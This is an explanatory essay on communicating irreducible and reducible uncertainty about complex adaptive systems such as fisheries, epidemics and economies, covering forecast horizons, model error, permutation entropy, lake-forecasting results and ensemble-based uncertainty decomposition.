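# How AI systems should communicate irreducible uncertainty about complex adaptive systems

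## Complex adaptive systems and the kinds of uncertainty

A complex adaptive system has many parts that change their behaviour in response to one another and to their surroundings. Ecosystems are the textbook case, and other examples include epidemics, living tissue and economies. People use forecasts about such systems to decide how much fish to catch, which drug to prescribe or where to set interest rates, and AI systems increasingly produce those forecasts or explain them to the people deciding. Part of the answer is often unknowable in advance, however much data anyone collects. An AI adviser therefore has to communicate how likely the different outcomes are, and whether the remaining uncertainty comes from missing information or can't be reduced by collecting more. Statisticians and engineers have names for these two kinds of uncertainty and have argued for decades about how to distinguish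 them.

### Fisheries, tumours and economies

A glossary from the US National Academies, following the ecologist Simon Levin, defines complex adaptive systems as those in which individual agents interact, their interactions have large-scale consequences, and those consequences in turn affect what the individuals do. Levin (2003), in *Complex adaptive systems*, applied the idea to systems "from cells to societies".

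In a fishery, boats reduce the stock, which changes what they can catch and earn, and the crews respond. *Managing ecological thresholds of a risky commons* treats such cases as coupled systems, in which human actions alter ecological variables that in turn alter what people do. Crews can respond in many ways. In *Uneven adaptive capacity among fishers in a sea of change*, Stoll, Fuller and Crona (2017) grouped Maine's commercial fishers by the set of fisheries each one relies on and found more than 600 combinations. A quota cut in one fishery can therefore send boats into several others, and a model of the fish alone will not capture this shift.

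A population of cells adapts to drug treatment without any cell making a decision. The cells of a tumour, or the bacteria in an infection, differ slightly from one another. The drug kills the susceptible ones, the resistant ones use the space and nutrients left behind, and after some generations their descendants dominate. A dose that worked in the first month can fail in the sixth because the treatment has changed the makeup of the population.

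The agents in an economy are firms, households and governments, which react to prices, policy and what they expect each other to do. Psych Safety's *Ecosystems and the Biosphere as Complex Adaptive Systems* summarises a list of typical features that Levin borrowed from the economist Brian Arthur and colleagues, including the lack of any global controller, continual adaptation and perpetual novelty. Novelty is a particular problem for forecasters because the records of the last financial crisis contain nothing about products that banks invented afterwards.

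The word "adaptive" can mislead. *Two Meanings of Complex Adaptive Systems* separates systems that are adaptive as wholes, such as a brain or an immune system, from systems whose members each follow adaptive strategies, such as an ecosystem of many species. Natural selection acted on whole animals, giving them immune systems that protect the whole animal. Nothing comparable has shaped a fishery or an economy, so there is no general reason to expect either to recover on its own after a shock.

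### The coin, the unread thermometer and the reef

Irreducible uncertainty, which the technical literature calls aleatoric, is uncertainty that more data of the same kind would not remove. The next toss of a fair coin is the usual example. A hundred thousand earlier tosses give a very precise estimate of the 50% probability but don't help predict the next toss. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) states the general rule that additional data may improve the estimated probabilities but does not remove the variability.

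Reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty comes from missing data or knowledge. A thermometer recorded last night's lowest temperature and nobody has read it yet; the number exists, and a glance would settle the matter. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, have a neat example that sits right beside the coin. Does the Swahili word "kichwa" mean head or tail? Someone with no Swahili may be exactly as unsure as about a coin toss, over the same two answers, but a dictionary ends the doubt. (It means head.)

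A probability alone does not show whether the uncertainty behind it is aleatoric or epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every value from never landing heads to always landing heads equally likely. Averaging over these biases gives a 50% chance of heads, the same as for a coin known to be fair. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a National Academies chapter by a panel that reviewed methods for estimating earthquake hazard, describes a coin flip in which the uncertainty is all aleatoric before the flip and all epistemic once the coin has landed under someone's hand. A rational person should still accept the same bets after the flip as before it.

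Deep uncertainty is a situation in which experts cannot agree on, or defend, the model or the probabilities to use. For example, coral reefs can have thresholds beyond which a sudden, damaging and irreversible change sets in. Ecologists might agree that a reef under growing pressure from fishing has such a threshold but disagree about where it lies and which processes drive the change. If the reef has never collapsed before, they have no past collapses to study to settle the disagreement. Each model gives a probability of collapse, but nobody can show which model is right.

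Papers classify this third kind of uncertainty differently. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) counts it as the part of epistemic uncertainty where there is little prospect of consensus on the numbers. It does not count disagreement over details as deep uncertainty when experts share the broad picture, because they can rerun the analysis with different values for the disputed figures and see whether the answer changes. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) instead makes a separate category for doubt about the frame itself, meaning whether the analyst has picked the right variables and categories. Under either classification, an adviser who gave a single precise probability would be claiming more than anybody knows.

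### Irreducible relative to what

The coin toss is an imperfect example of irreducible uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* that anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance. The uncertainty is irreducible only for someone without the instruments to measure that state, such as a person watching from across the table.

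Suppose a biologist wants to tell two species of fish apart by length, but their lengths overlap. Measuring ten thousand more fish will show precisely how much they overlap, but it won't help identify a fish from the middle of that range. Recording a second feature, such as body depth, may separate the species completely. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use an abstract version of this case to argue that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the chosen setting. They add that the extra feature lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data.

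*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that uncertainty can come from a lack of knowledge and still not shrink with more of the usual data. The proof uses two sites and one hidden fact, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. At the first site, every observation is a fair coin flip unrelated to the hidden fact. At the second, every observation equals the hidden fact. The forecaster must predict an observation at the second site using training data only from the first. Even a million data points from the first site don't improve the prediction, but a single observation from the second would remove all the uncertainty.

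Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on both the uncertainty and the way of gathering data, and divides epistemic uncertainty into the part that more of the same data would remove and the part that only a different source of data would remove. Real data are seldom as useless as those from the first site, but Young also shows that the number of observations needed grows in inverse proportion to the share that comes from the informative site. When that share is small, nearly useless data are therefore about as bad as useless data for anyone with a limited budget. A fishery that has decades of landing records but has never surveyed its nursery grounds may be in roughly this position.

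*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty that is irreducible relative to a chosen model, as with a die roll, from uncertainty that is part of the underlying physical theory. The second kind rarely comes up with fish stocks or economies. For those systems, it matters whether anyone could make a measurement before the decision is due that would narrow the range of outcomes. For some systems, the measured limits of prediction are tight.

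### A modelling choice, and what survives of it

The classic statement of the relative view is *Aleatory or epistemic?*, by the structural engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009). They define the two kinds of uncertainty relative to the person building the model. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. The same quantity can therefore be epistemic in one model and aleatory in another, with no change in the world.

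In the earthquake panel's chapter, one analyst treats earthquakes in a region as random, with a constant average rate. Another models an uncertain number of faults, each with an uncertain location, extent and state of stress. Since little is known about the faults, both analysts get about the same average hazard and are about equally unsure about future earthquakes, but far more of the second analyst's uncertainty is epistemic. Any decision rule based only on the epistemic share would therefore give different answers depending on which of the two legitimate models was used.

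Machine learning researchers still disagree about whether to keep the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that a two-way split is too coarse to cover all the quantities researchers care about. According to Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Sale and colleagues defend the split by attributing its alleged failures to particular mathematical frameworks. Alamri and colleagues derive the competing measures from a model and a scoring rule chosen beforehand.

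An adviser can keep most of what is useful in the distinction by stating the set-up explicitly. "No survey we could run before March would narrow this" can be checked and helps someone decide whether to wait, whereas "This cannot be known" is nearly always too strong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant to a person who must decide now. It becomes relevant once that person can delay the decision or pay to find out more.

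The earthquake panel reached a similar view from an engineering perspective. It argued that a decision should take into account how much of the total uncertainty might be explained later, because a revised estimate can be expensive. If the estimated hazard rises above a legal limit after a plant has opened, the owner faces a costly refit, whereas a fall in the estimate brings only modest gains. An owner who expects the estimate to change therefore has reason to build in a safety margin from the start.

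Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen stress another reason for sorting uncertainties, which is that an unknown shared by several events makes them correlated. If a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, and both are equally likely, the chance of heads on one toss is 50%, the same as for a fair coin. But the chance of ten heads in a row is about 1.4%, against 0.1% for a fair coin, because if the coin favours heads, it does so on every toss. Similarly, if more fish die of natural causes than scientists assume, that is probably true every year, and a manager who treats the years as independent will underestimate the risk of a long run of bad years.

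### The manager's question

Suppose a fishery manager asks an AI system about next year's spawning stock, the total weight of fish old enough to breed. The estimate is 120,000 tonnes. The manager then asks whether the stock will fall below 100,000 tonnes, the limit below which the fishery's rules treat breeding as at risk.

"No" would be a poor answer, even though the estimate is 20,000 tonnes above the limit. That margin is comfortable if past estimates have been close to the outcome, but thin if they have often missed by more than 20,000 tonnes. The manager needs the odds, which a probability forecast gives directly as a percentage chance that the stock ends up below 100,000 tonnes. A prediction interval instead gives a range of tonnages meant to contain the outcome at a stated rate, such as 95%. At the same rate, a wider range means more uncertainty. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner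 and Toner, 2024) illustrates this by comparing a forecast high of 82 to 88 degrees Fahrenheit with one of 83 to 85.

Neither figure is much use unless it is calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Rudner and Toner give the example of a system that reads eye scans. Of the scans to which it gives an 80% chance of disease, eight in ten should turn out to show disease. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, so a single good or bad year for the stock would not prove the AI system right or wrong.

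Calibration can also fail under distribution shift, a change between the conditions a model learned from and those in which people use it. A self-driving car trained in San Francisco faces such a shift when it first drives through snow in Boston. Rudner and Toner warn that a model with a good record may lose its calibration on data that differ meaningfully from its training data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an extreme example, in which an observer estimates a coin's bias from a run of tosses, with a sensible margin of error. The observer can no longer rely on that estimate once somebody may have swapped the coin. A fishery changes when the water warms, a predator moves in, or the fleet adopts new habits after a new quota, and past data then no longer quite describe it.

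So the manager also needs to know what would change the odds. The manager controls some of that, because next year's stock depends on how much the boats are allowed to catch this year. A single probability is hard to act on if it is given without the quota it assumes.

The manager also has to decide whether to wait for more data, and the answer depends on the kind of uncertainty. Another survey could sharpen the estimate of how many fish are alive now, since that number is already fixed but not precisely known. It would do little to predict how many young fish will survive the coming winter, which is closer to chance given what anyone currently measures. And if experts disagree about whether a stock below 100,000 tonnes would recover at all, another survey is unlikely to resolve the disagreement, and fishing would continue in the meantime.

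## Why more data do not remove the uncertainty

More data usually improve a forecast, but for a complex adaptive system they can soon stop helping. Small measurement errors grow, chance events change the outcome, the model's equations may have the wrong form, and the system itself changes. New data affect these four causes differently, so it helps an adviser to know which one limits a given forecast.

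Researchers often express the combined effect as a forecast horizon, which is how far ahead a forecast still beats a simple baseline, such as the long-run average, by a useful margin. Others set a maximum tolerable error and measure how far ahead the forecast stays within it. Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2024), in *The Ecological Forecast Horizon Revisited*, point out that the tolerance depends on the user. An error of 2°C may be fine in a general weather forecast but too large for a farmer trying to save a crop.

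### Small errors that grow

In some systems, two almost identical starting states lead to very different futures. This is sensitive dependence on initial conditions, popularly known as the butterfly effect. *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2017) defines a strong form in which the gap between two nearby paths grows exponentially, multiplying by e (about 2.7) in every period of length 1/λ, where λ is the growth rate of error.

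The horizon follows in two steps. If the starting error is δ, the error after time t is δ multiplied by e to the power λt. The forecast stops being useful at the time T when this error reaches the largest tolerable error, Δ. Setting the two equal, dividing by δ and taking natural logarithms gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose biologists count an animal population to within 1%, errors grow exponentially at a rate of 0.5 a year, and the people using the forecast can tolerate an error of 50%. Then T, the time the forecast stays within that limit, is 2 × ln 50, or about 7.8 years. If the biologists make their count ten times more precise, T becomes 2 × ln 500, or about 12.4 years. Each tenfold improvement in precision adds only about 4.6 years.

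This is a small gain for the money, because when the error in a count comes from random sampling, making it ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many samples. Halving the error growth rate λ would help far more, since it would double the horizon, but λ is a property of the system that no survey can change. The formula is also idealised. Real growth rates vary with the system's state, and errors stop growing once they are as large as the system's normal range.

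Sensitive dependence still allows reliable probabilities in principle. A forecaster with a perfect model can run it from many slightly different starting points and report how often each outcome occurs. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) stress in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* that these probabilities stay informative long after any single predicted path has become useless. The probabilities spread out until they match the system's long-run behaviour. The forecast then adds nothing to the historical average, but it is not misleading.

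### Births, mutations and chance meetings

Chance limits prediction even in systems with no butterfly effect. Suppose each of 20 animals has a 50% chance of surviving the winter. On average ten survive, but the standard deviation is about 2.2 animals, or 22% of that average. For 20,000 animals, the standard deviation is about 0.7% of the average. Even knowing the survival probability exactly would not reduce either figure.

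Chance matters most when numbers are small, as with a species near extinction or the first few cases of an epidemic. It also matters when a rare event has large consequences, such as the mutation that first makes a tumour cell resistant to a drug. Measuring the average mutation rate more precisely won't reveal the month in which that mutation happens.

*The ecological forecast limit revisited* (2024), a later version of the paper by Wesselkamp and colleagues, uses a simulation to isolate the effect of chance. The simulation is based on the Ricker model, a standard equation for how a population changes from one generation to the next, with settings that rule out chaos. The growth rate and the population size that the environment can sustain both vary randomly by about 3% each generation. The forecaster knows the starting population to within about 0.1% and uses the same model that generates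 the "real" population.

Even under these generous conditions, the first forecast, made from 1,000 simulated futures, reached its limit after 9 generations, when it was no better than the long-run distribution. When the simulation started from other points, the limit averaged about 16 generations, with a standard deviation of 12. A quarter of the forecasts reached it within about 6 generations, and another quarter lasted beyond 20. Because the limit is uncertain, an adviser who quotes only the average will often be wrong about how long a particular forecast will last.

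Small, sputtering outbreaks may be harder to predict than large waves. A few chance meetings decide whether a small outbreak continues, whereas in a large one the effects of chance average out over thousands of meetings. The results of Scarpino and Petri (2019), in *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks*, fit this idea. They simulated infections spreading through networks of 1,000 people, both below and above the threshold at which an infection can sustain itself.

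### A fish pond and a slightly wrong equation

Frigg and colleagues argue that errors in the form of the model are worse than either bad measurements or chaos. In their example, a pond holds fast-breeding fish, and r is their density as a share of the most the pond can hold. An apprentice forecaster believes that next week's density will be 4r(1 − r), a well-known equation for population growth. The true rule gives that formula 90% of the weight and a slightly different curve the other 10%. Over one week, the two rules' predictions differ by at most 0.005, or 0.5% of the pond's capacity.

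Because small errors in the starting density can grow, the apprentice ran the model from 1,024 starting densities, all consistent with the measurements. Frigg and colleagues ran the same starting points through the true rule. After two and four weeks, the two sets of probabilities overlapped fairly well. After eight weeks they hardly overlapped, so the apprentice gave high probabilities to densities that did not occur and tiny ones to those that did. When the researchers repeated the exercise with 2,048 sets of starting points, the apprentice's eight-week probabilities were in line with the true ones in only about a quarter of the cases, and almost half were about as far off as in the original example.

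The apprentice's forecasts were unreliable even at four weeks, when the probabilities still looked good. Frigg and colleagues imagined a casino that set its odds from these forecasts. Nine gamblers, who knew nothing that the casino didn't, started with £1,000 each and followed simple rules, such as always staking a tenth of their money on events to which the casino gave a probability between 1/16 and 1/8. After 2,500 rounds, seven of them had at least ten times their original money and two were broke. In 2,048 repeats with different starting points, a casino with £1 million always went bust, usually within a few rounds.

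More measurements of the pond would help the apprentice estimate the starting density and tune the numbers in the equation, but no choice of numbers turns a wrong equation into the right one. Running the model more times doesn't help either, since every run uses the same equation. Frigg and colleagues conclude that even a slight structural error compromises the probabilities from a nonlinear model, in which effects are not proportional to causes. They want to shift the burden of proof to anyone who forecasts with such a model, who should have to show that it is structurally stable, which roughly means that a small change to its equations changes its paths only a little.

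Nabergall and colleagues accept that small differences between models sometimes matter a great deal. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy came ashore, the main European weather model predicted that it would hit New York, while its American counterpart predicted that it would head out to sea. But they deny that the pond example shows this is normal. They prove that any function, if scaled down enough, can be added to the apprentice's equation without exceeding the same one-week error. The equations near the apprentice's therefore include some that diverge quickly and some that stay close forever, so picking one that diverges gives no evidence about the kind of mistake scientists usually make.

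They also argue that structural stability is the wrong test, because it concerns the shape of a system's paths and doesn't measure how large the errors become or how soon. One nearby model with differently shaped paths is enough to make a model structurally unstable, even if almost all other nearby models give nearly the same forecasts. The solar system is structurally unstable by this definition, yet astronomers predict it very well. The standard test also requires each density to have only one possible predecessor, so it doesn't apply to the pond equation, in which densities of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84.

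Frigg and Smith (2022) reply in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* that these criticisms fail. They restate the claim that, for models with structurally unstable dynamics, structural error limits useful probability forecasts in principle. But the original paper had conceded that it had only a plausibility argument, not a rigorous proof, that structural instability leads to diverging probabilities. The pond example shows that a model can be very accurate one step ahead and give terrible probabilities eight steps ahead. It doesn't show how common this is, and Nabergall and colleagues seem right that forecasters have to check case by case.

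An AI adviser can't judge a model's reliability by the spread of the model's simulations, because a wrong model can produce a narrow spread around the wrong answer. Thompson and Smith argue in *Escape from model land* that decisions are more robust when based on the best estimate of real-world quantities than when based on what is optimal inside an imperfect simulation. In practice, this means comparing earlier forecasts with what happened, using forecasts made as far ahead as the one needed now.

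### When the rules change

When the parts of a system adapt, sometimes to the forecast itself, old data reflect rules that no longer hold, and forecasts based on them can become miscalibrated. Scarpino and Petri measured this effect in disease records using permutation entropy, which estimates how predictable a time series is without modeling it.

The calculation is simple. Take weekly case counts and look at them three weeks at a time, ignoring the size of the numbers and noting only their order. There are six possible patterns, including a steady rise, a steady fall and a peak in the middle. Work out the share p of windows that show each pattern, add up −p log p over the patterns, and divide by log 6 so that the maximum is 1. Predictability is 1 minus the result. A series in which all six patterns are equally common has a predictability of 0. One made of long, steady rises and equally long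 falls uses almost only two of the patterns and scores about 0.6. (Scarpino and Petri also varied the length of the window to suit each series.)

Scarpino and Petri measured predictability in more than 25 years of weekly records from US states for nine diseases, including influenza, measles, dengue and whooping cough. Most single outbreaks were predictable, but for every disease, predictability fell as the record got longer. In systems with fixed rules, even chaotic ones, predictability stays constant or improves as the record grows. They therefore infer that the rules were shifting as immunity, travel, behaviour and the pathogens changed from one outbreak to the next.

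Scarpino and Petri used measles vaccination as a natural experiment. After widespread vaccination began, the disease became less predictable, and the mix of weekly patterns changed in states across the country. Permutation entropy does not depend on the size of the numbers, so the drop in cases cannot by itself account for the change, though it may have contributed indirectly because smaller outbreaks depend more on chance. Whatever the cause, decades of records from before the vaccine were a poor guide to the years after it. Scarpino and Petri add that testing models against a long record can't guarantee picking the right one for any particular period within it.

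*Detecting stochasticity in population time series* (2024) warns that a weighted version of permutation entropy is sensitive to noise and may be biased by the length of the series. This matters because the finding here is about length. As precautions, Scarpino and Petri kept each window longer than the number of possible patterns and checked that their estimates had settled to within 1%. The downward trend is probably real, but the exact values are less reliable.

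### A hundred thousand lake forecasts

A more direct way to find a limit is to collect real forecasts and compare them with what happens. The National Ecological Observatory Network (NEON) monitors ecosystems across the United States, and its forecasting challenge invites anyone to predict measurements before they are taken. *What can we learn from 100,000 freshwater forecasts?* (Olsson, Carey and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 100,475 forecasts that teams submitted in 2023 for seven lakes. The forecasts covered surface water temperature and dissolved oxygen from 1 to 30 days ahead. Each had to include an estimate of its uncertainty, and the scoring penalised both missing the outcome and giving needlessly wide ranges.

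The baseline was the average for the same day in earlier years, with its usual spread. Only 10 of 29 temperature models and 6 of 15 oxygen models beat it on average. (Both totals include a second baseline, which repeats the last observation.) The best temperature model improved the error score by 0.22°C, while the successful oxygen models gained at most 0.08 milligrams per litre. Lake temperature follows the seasons so closely that the date alone gives a good forecast, which leaves little for a model to add.

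On average, the ten successful temperature models no longer outperformed a calendar-based forecast at 15 to 25 days ahead, although one machine learning model, XGBoost, kept an advantage for the full 30 days. Models built on lake physics did very well at first but deteriorated after about ten days, when the weather forecasts they relied on were also getting worse. Olsson and colleagues suspect that the weather sets the limit, but say further analysis is needed to separate its effect from other errors that build up in the models.

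The horizon also varied from lake to lake. In two North Dakota lakes, the successful models beat the baseline for all 30 days on average, while in four of the others they beat it for 12 days at most. Much of the difference probably arose because the North Dakota lakes were unusually warm in 2023, which made the baseline, an average of earlier years, easy to beat. An adviser who tells a manager that forecasts are useful for 12 days should therefore also say what baseline they were compared with.

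Of the 18 temperature models that failed to beat the baseline, nine were also overconfident, with ranges that were too narrow, especially within the first week. Most of these weaker models included uncertainty in the weather but not uncertainty about the lake model itself. Several of the better models gave ranges that were too wide. Two that combined other models' forecasts gave ranges that were meant to contain 80% of outcomes but contained 91.5% and 96.2%.

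Data from seven lakes over one year are limited evidence for general claims about ecosystems. The Ecological Forecasting Initiative (EFI), which hosts the wider challenge, reports more than 93 million pairs of forecasts and observations from 81 sites since 2021.

### How much the data could tell anyone

The lake results show what particular models achieved. Catt (2026), in *On the Limits of Prediction*, asks how well any model could do with the same information. Catt scores forecasts by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, so lower is better. The expected loss is the sum of a part fixed by the available information and a part due to the model's own errors. A better model reduces only the second part.

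Suppose a population declines in half of all years. Always forecasting a 50% chance of decline gives a log loss of 0.69. Suppose the best possible forecast for next year, given everything measured this year, is 80% or 20%, equally often. Its expected loss is 0.50, so the data can reduce the loss by at most 0.19. A model that exaggerates these forecasts to 95% and 5% has an expected loss of 0.64 and loses nearly three-quarters of that improvement. Five years ahead, the best possible forecasts might be only 55% and 45%. The data could then reduce the expected loss by at most 0.005, however elaborate the model.

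The largest possible gain equals the mutual information between the available data and the future outcome, a standard measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Catt calls its value at each distance ahead the forecastability profile. The profile need not fall steadily. A seasonal series might be worth forecasting 1 to 7 and 11 to 13 months ahead but not 8 to 10, in which case a single number for the horizon would mislead. But researchers have to estimate the mutual information from past data, and a single profile describes the future only if the system keeps behaving as it did. Scarpino and Petri's results suggest that the behavior of epidemics often changes.

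Catt's limits also hold only for a stated set of information, and adding a new source can change them. Foini, Tizzoni and colleagues (2023), in *On the forecastability of food insecurity*, found this using daily survey data from six countries on an economic outcome, the share of people in a region who don't eat enough. These series looked very hard to forecast when judged by permutation entropy. Their predictability never exceeded 0.5 and often dropped to between 0.1 and 0.2 within ten days, closer to that of financial prices than to that of infectious diseases.

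The researchers then gave a machine learning model information from outside the series, including food prices, deaths from conflict, rainfall and the dates of Ramadan. Its 30-day forecasts explained 72% of the variation in Yemen, compared with 65% for repeating the last measurement, and 47% in Syria, compared with 31%. Repeating the last measurement was good enough up to about two weeks ahead. The researchers did not test forecasts beyond 30 days, so the useful horizon in these two countries is at least that long, despite the discouraging entropy scores.

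In the other four countries (Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Mali and Nigeria), the same model was less accurate than assuming the last measurement would stay the same, however far ahead it forecast. Each country had less than half as much training data as Yemen, and Foini and colleagues found that performance improved sharply with more data. More data of the same kind would therefore probably help in these countries, although the study can't fully separate the amount of data from other differences between them. The poor results for Mali, for example, don't show that food insecurity there is inherently unpredictable, because the model had only a short record to learn from.

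### What would show that a floor has been reached

The limits described so far, including the ones for lakes, might only reflect bad models. Pennekamp and colleagues (2019), in *The intrinsic predictability of ecological time series*, note that one model's performance can't show whether the system is hard to predict or the model fits it poorly. They suggest comparing forecast error with permutation entropy, and found that the two are correlated across 461 ecological series. If a model's errors are much larger than is usual for a series with that entropy, the model or the data are probably at fault. If the errors are about as large as usual, the forecaster may be near the limit of what can be predicted from the series' own history. The food data show why the restriction to a series' own history matters.

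Another check is the perfect-model test described by Wesselkamp and colleagues, which treats one run of a model as reality and measures how far ahead other runs, from slightly different starting points, can predict it. This horizon is an upper bound for that model, and its horizon against real observations is a lower bound. A wide gap between the two means there is room for improvement, but a narrow gap is weaker evidence of a real limit than it seems, because the upper bound assumes that the model is right. The apprentice at the fish pond could have run this test without learning anything about the missing part of the equation.

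Evidence for a limit on prediction is more persuasive when models of very different kinds fail at the same distance ahead. The lake challenge doesn't quite show this, because its physical models lost their skill quickly and some machine learning models lost it slowly. Agreement would also have been weaker evidence than it seemed, because six of the seven physical models in one family shared similar equations and the same weather inputs. Models that use the same weather forecast will all fail when it fails, and a better forecast might let them all predict further ahead.

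The horizon formula gives a sharper test of whether growing measurement errors are the real limit. If they are, making the starting measurements ten times more precise should extend the horizon by (1/λ) ln 10, and improving the model should do little. If better models keep extending the horizon while the measurements stay the same, forecasts have not yet reached the irreducible limit. Nabergall and colleagues put weather forecasting in the second group, saying that the form of the models is the dominant source of error growth and that forecasts have improved partly because the models have. Even in a field famous for chaos, then, better models have reduced some of the uncertainty that looked irreducible.

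None of the field studies described here passes all of these tests. The Ricker simulation comes closest to a true floor, but only because its makers wrote the rules of the system they were forecasting, which made their model correct by construction. For a real fishery or epidemic, the evidence can support only the narrower claim that several different kinds of model, given the data now available, have failed to beat a named baseline beyond a certain date. An AI adviser can check that claim against the record and revise it when someone finds a better model or a new source of data.

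## Whether a model can tell the unknowable from what it has not learned

Records of past forecasts show roughly how far ahead a kind of forecast stays useful. An adviser often also needs to know whether more data or a better model would reduce the uncertainty behind a particular 60% forecast. Machine learning researchers have built many methods that estimate, for each prediction, how much of the uncertainty could be reduced this way and how much could not. These methods produce numbers easily, but checking those numbers requires a kind of data that is rarely available for ecosystems and economies.

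### Splitting the entropy

The standard method starts from entropy, a measure of how uncertain a forecast is. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, the entropy is H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). With logarithms to base 2, a 50% forecast has an entropy of 1 bit, and a forecast of 0% or 100% has an entropy of 0.

Now suppose the forecaster has several models that all fit the training data but give different probabilities, with an average of p̄. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, write the usual decomposition as

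H(p̄) = average of H(p) + [H(p̄) − average of H(p)]

The first term on the right is the expected entropy, the uncertainty that would remain on average even if we knew which model was right. It estimates the irreducible uncertainty. The term in brackets is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of model. It estimates the reducible uncertainty and is large when the models disagree.

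For example, if one model gives 90% and another 30%, the average is 60%, which has an entropy of 0.971 bits. The two models' entropies are 0.469 and 0.881 bits, which average 0.675. The difference is 0.296 bits, so the method counts about 30% of the uncertainty as reducible. If both models had given 60%, the total would have been the same, but the method would have counted all of it as irreducible.

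The models usually come from a deep ensemble, a set of copies of one neural network that differ only in the random elements of their training. Training many large language models is expensive, so *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes a cheaper approach in which the copies share most of a training run and then continue separately, with the data in different orders. According to *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), ensembles capture the uncertainty that comes from randomness in training, which in its experiments was larger than the uncertainty about which data happened to be in the training set.

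### When the copies agree on a mistake

The copies of a network in an ensemble also share its faults. *Position* (2025), which argues that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete, demonstrates this with artificial data that contain almost no noise. The ensemble's average prediction was systematically off, and the method treated this shared error as noise in the data. It therefore overestimated the irreducible uncertainty and underestimated the reducible uncertainty, even though a better model would have removed the error.

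*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* calls the part of the uncertainty that such methods miss "invisible", and finds that the visible share grows as language models get larger. This is encouraging for text prediction, but it is weaker evidence about fisheries or economies, where the missing information may be a measurement that no model of any size has received.

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) questions the formula's two measures and the idea that the two kinds of uncertainty add up. One fault, listed in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), is that mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. For the earlier example of a coin with an unknown bias, the formula counts 0.72 bits of the 1 bit of total uncertainty as irreducible.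 That fairly describes how much doubt would remain, on average, after someone learned the bias, but it is a poor measure of how little anyone knows about the coin.

That paper favors a split based on variance, in which p̄(1 − p̄) equals the average of p(1 − p) plus the variance of p. For the models that gave 90% and 30%, the split is 0.24 = 0.15 + 0.09. The variance term, 0.09, is the reducible part, so 38% of the uncertainty counts as reducible instead of 30%. An adviser who quotes either percentage should say which measure it comes from.

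### One outcome cannot settle it

Two forecasters can both give an event a 60% chance while one is much surer of that figure. A Beta distribution can represent this difference by spreading belief over all the probabilities from 0 to 1. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) compares Beta(30, 20) with Beta(3, 2). The mean of Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b), so both have a mean of 0.6, but the standard deviation is about 0.07 for the first and 0.20 for the second. The first forecaster thinks the true probability is close to 60%, while the second would not be surprised if it were 40% or 80%.

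Both forecasters gave the event a 60% chance, so they earn the same score whether or not it happens. Collecting more one-off events doesn't help, because about 600 of every 1,000 should occur under either belief.

Two independent outcomes from the same case can distinguish a Beta(30, 20) belief about the probability of a yes from a Beta(3, 2) belief, even though both have a mean of 0.6. If the true probability is p, the chance of two yeses is p². Averaged over a belief, this equals the squared mean plus the variance, which is about 0.365 for Beta(30, 20) and 0.40 for Beta(3, 2). The two outcomes should therefore disagree in about 47% of cases under the first belief and 40% under the second. With about 200 cases, each observed twice, that gap would be about twice the sampling error.

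Some researchers have tried to avoid the need for repeated outcomes by training a model to output a whole distribution over probabilities. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) shows that the simplest training loss, which averages an ordinary loss over that distribution, is lowest when the model puts all the weight on one value. After three heads in five tosses, the model minimises this loss by reporting a 60% chance of heads with complete confidence, exactly as it would after 3,000 heads in 5,000 tosses.

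The common remedy adds a penalty for moving away from total ignorance. Bengs and colleagues tried this on simulated coins, measuring the spread of the resulting distribution on a scale from 0 (a single value) to about 10 (total ignorance). With a penalty weight of 0.00001, the spread was 0 after ten tosses. With a weight of 10, it was 9.96 after ten tosses and still 4.87 after 100,000, which is enough data to determine the coin's bias almost exactly. The engineer chooses this weight, so the reported uncertainty depends heavily on a setting unrelated to the coin.

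A different loss function is unlikely to help. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability it actually believes. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) proved that no equivalent rule rewards an honest distribution over probabilities if the loss meets either of two broad conditions. They note that these conditions don't cover every conceivable loss.

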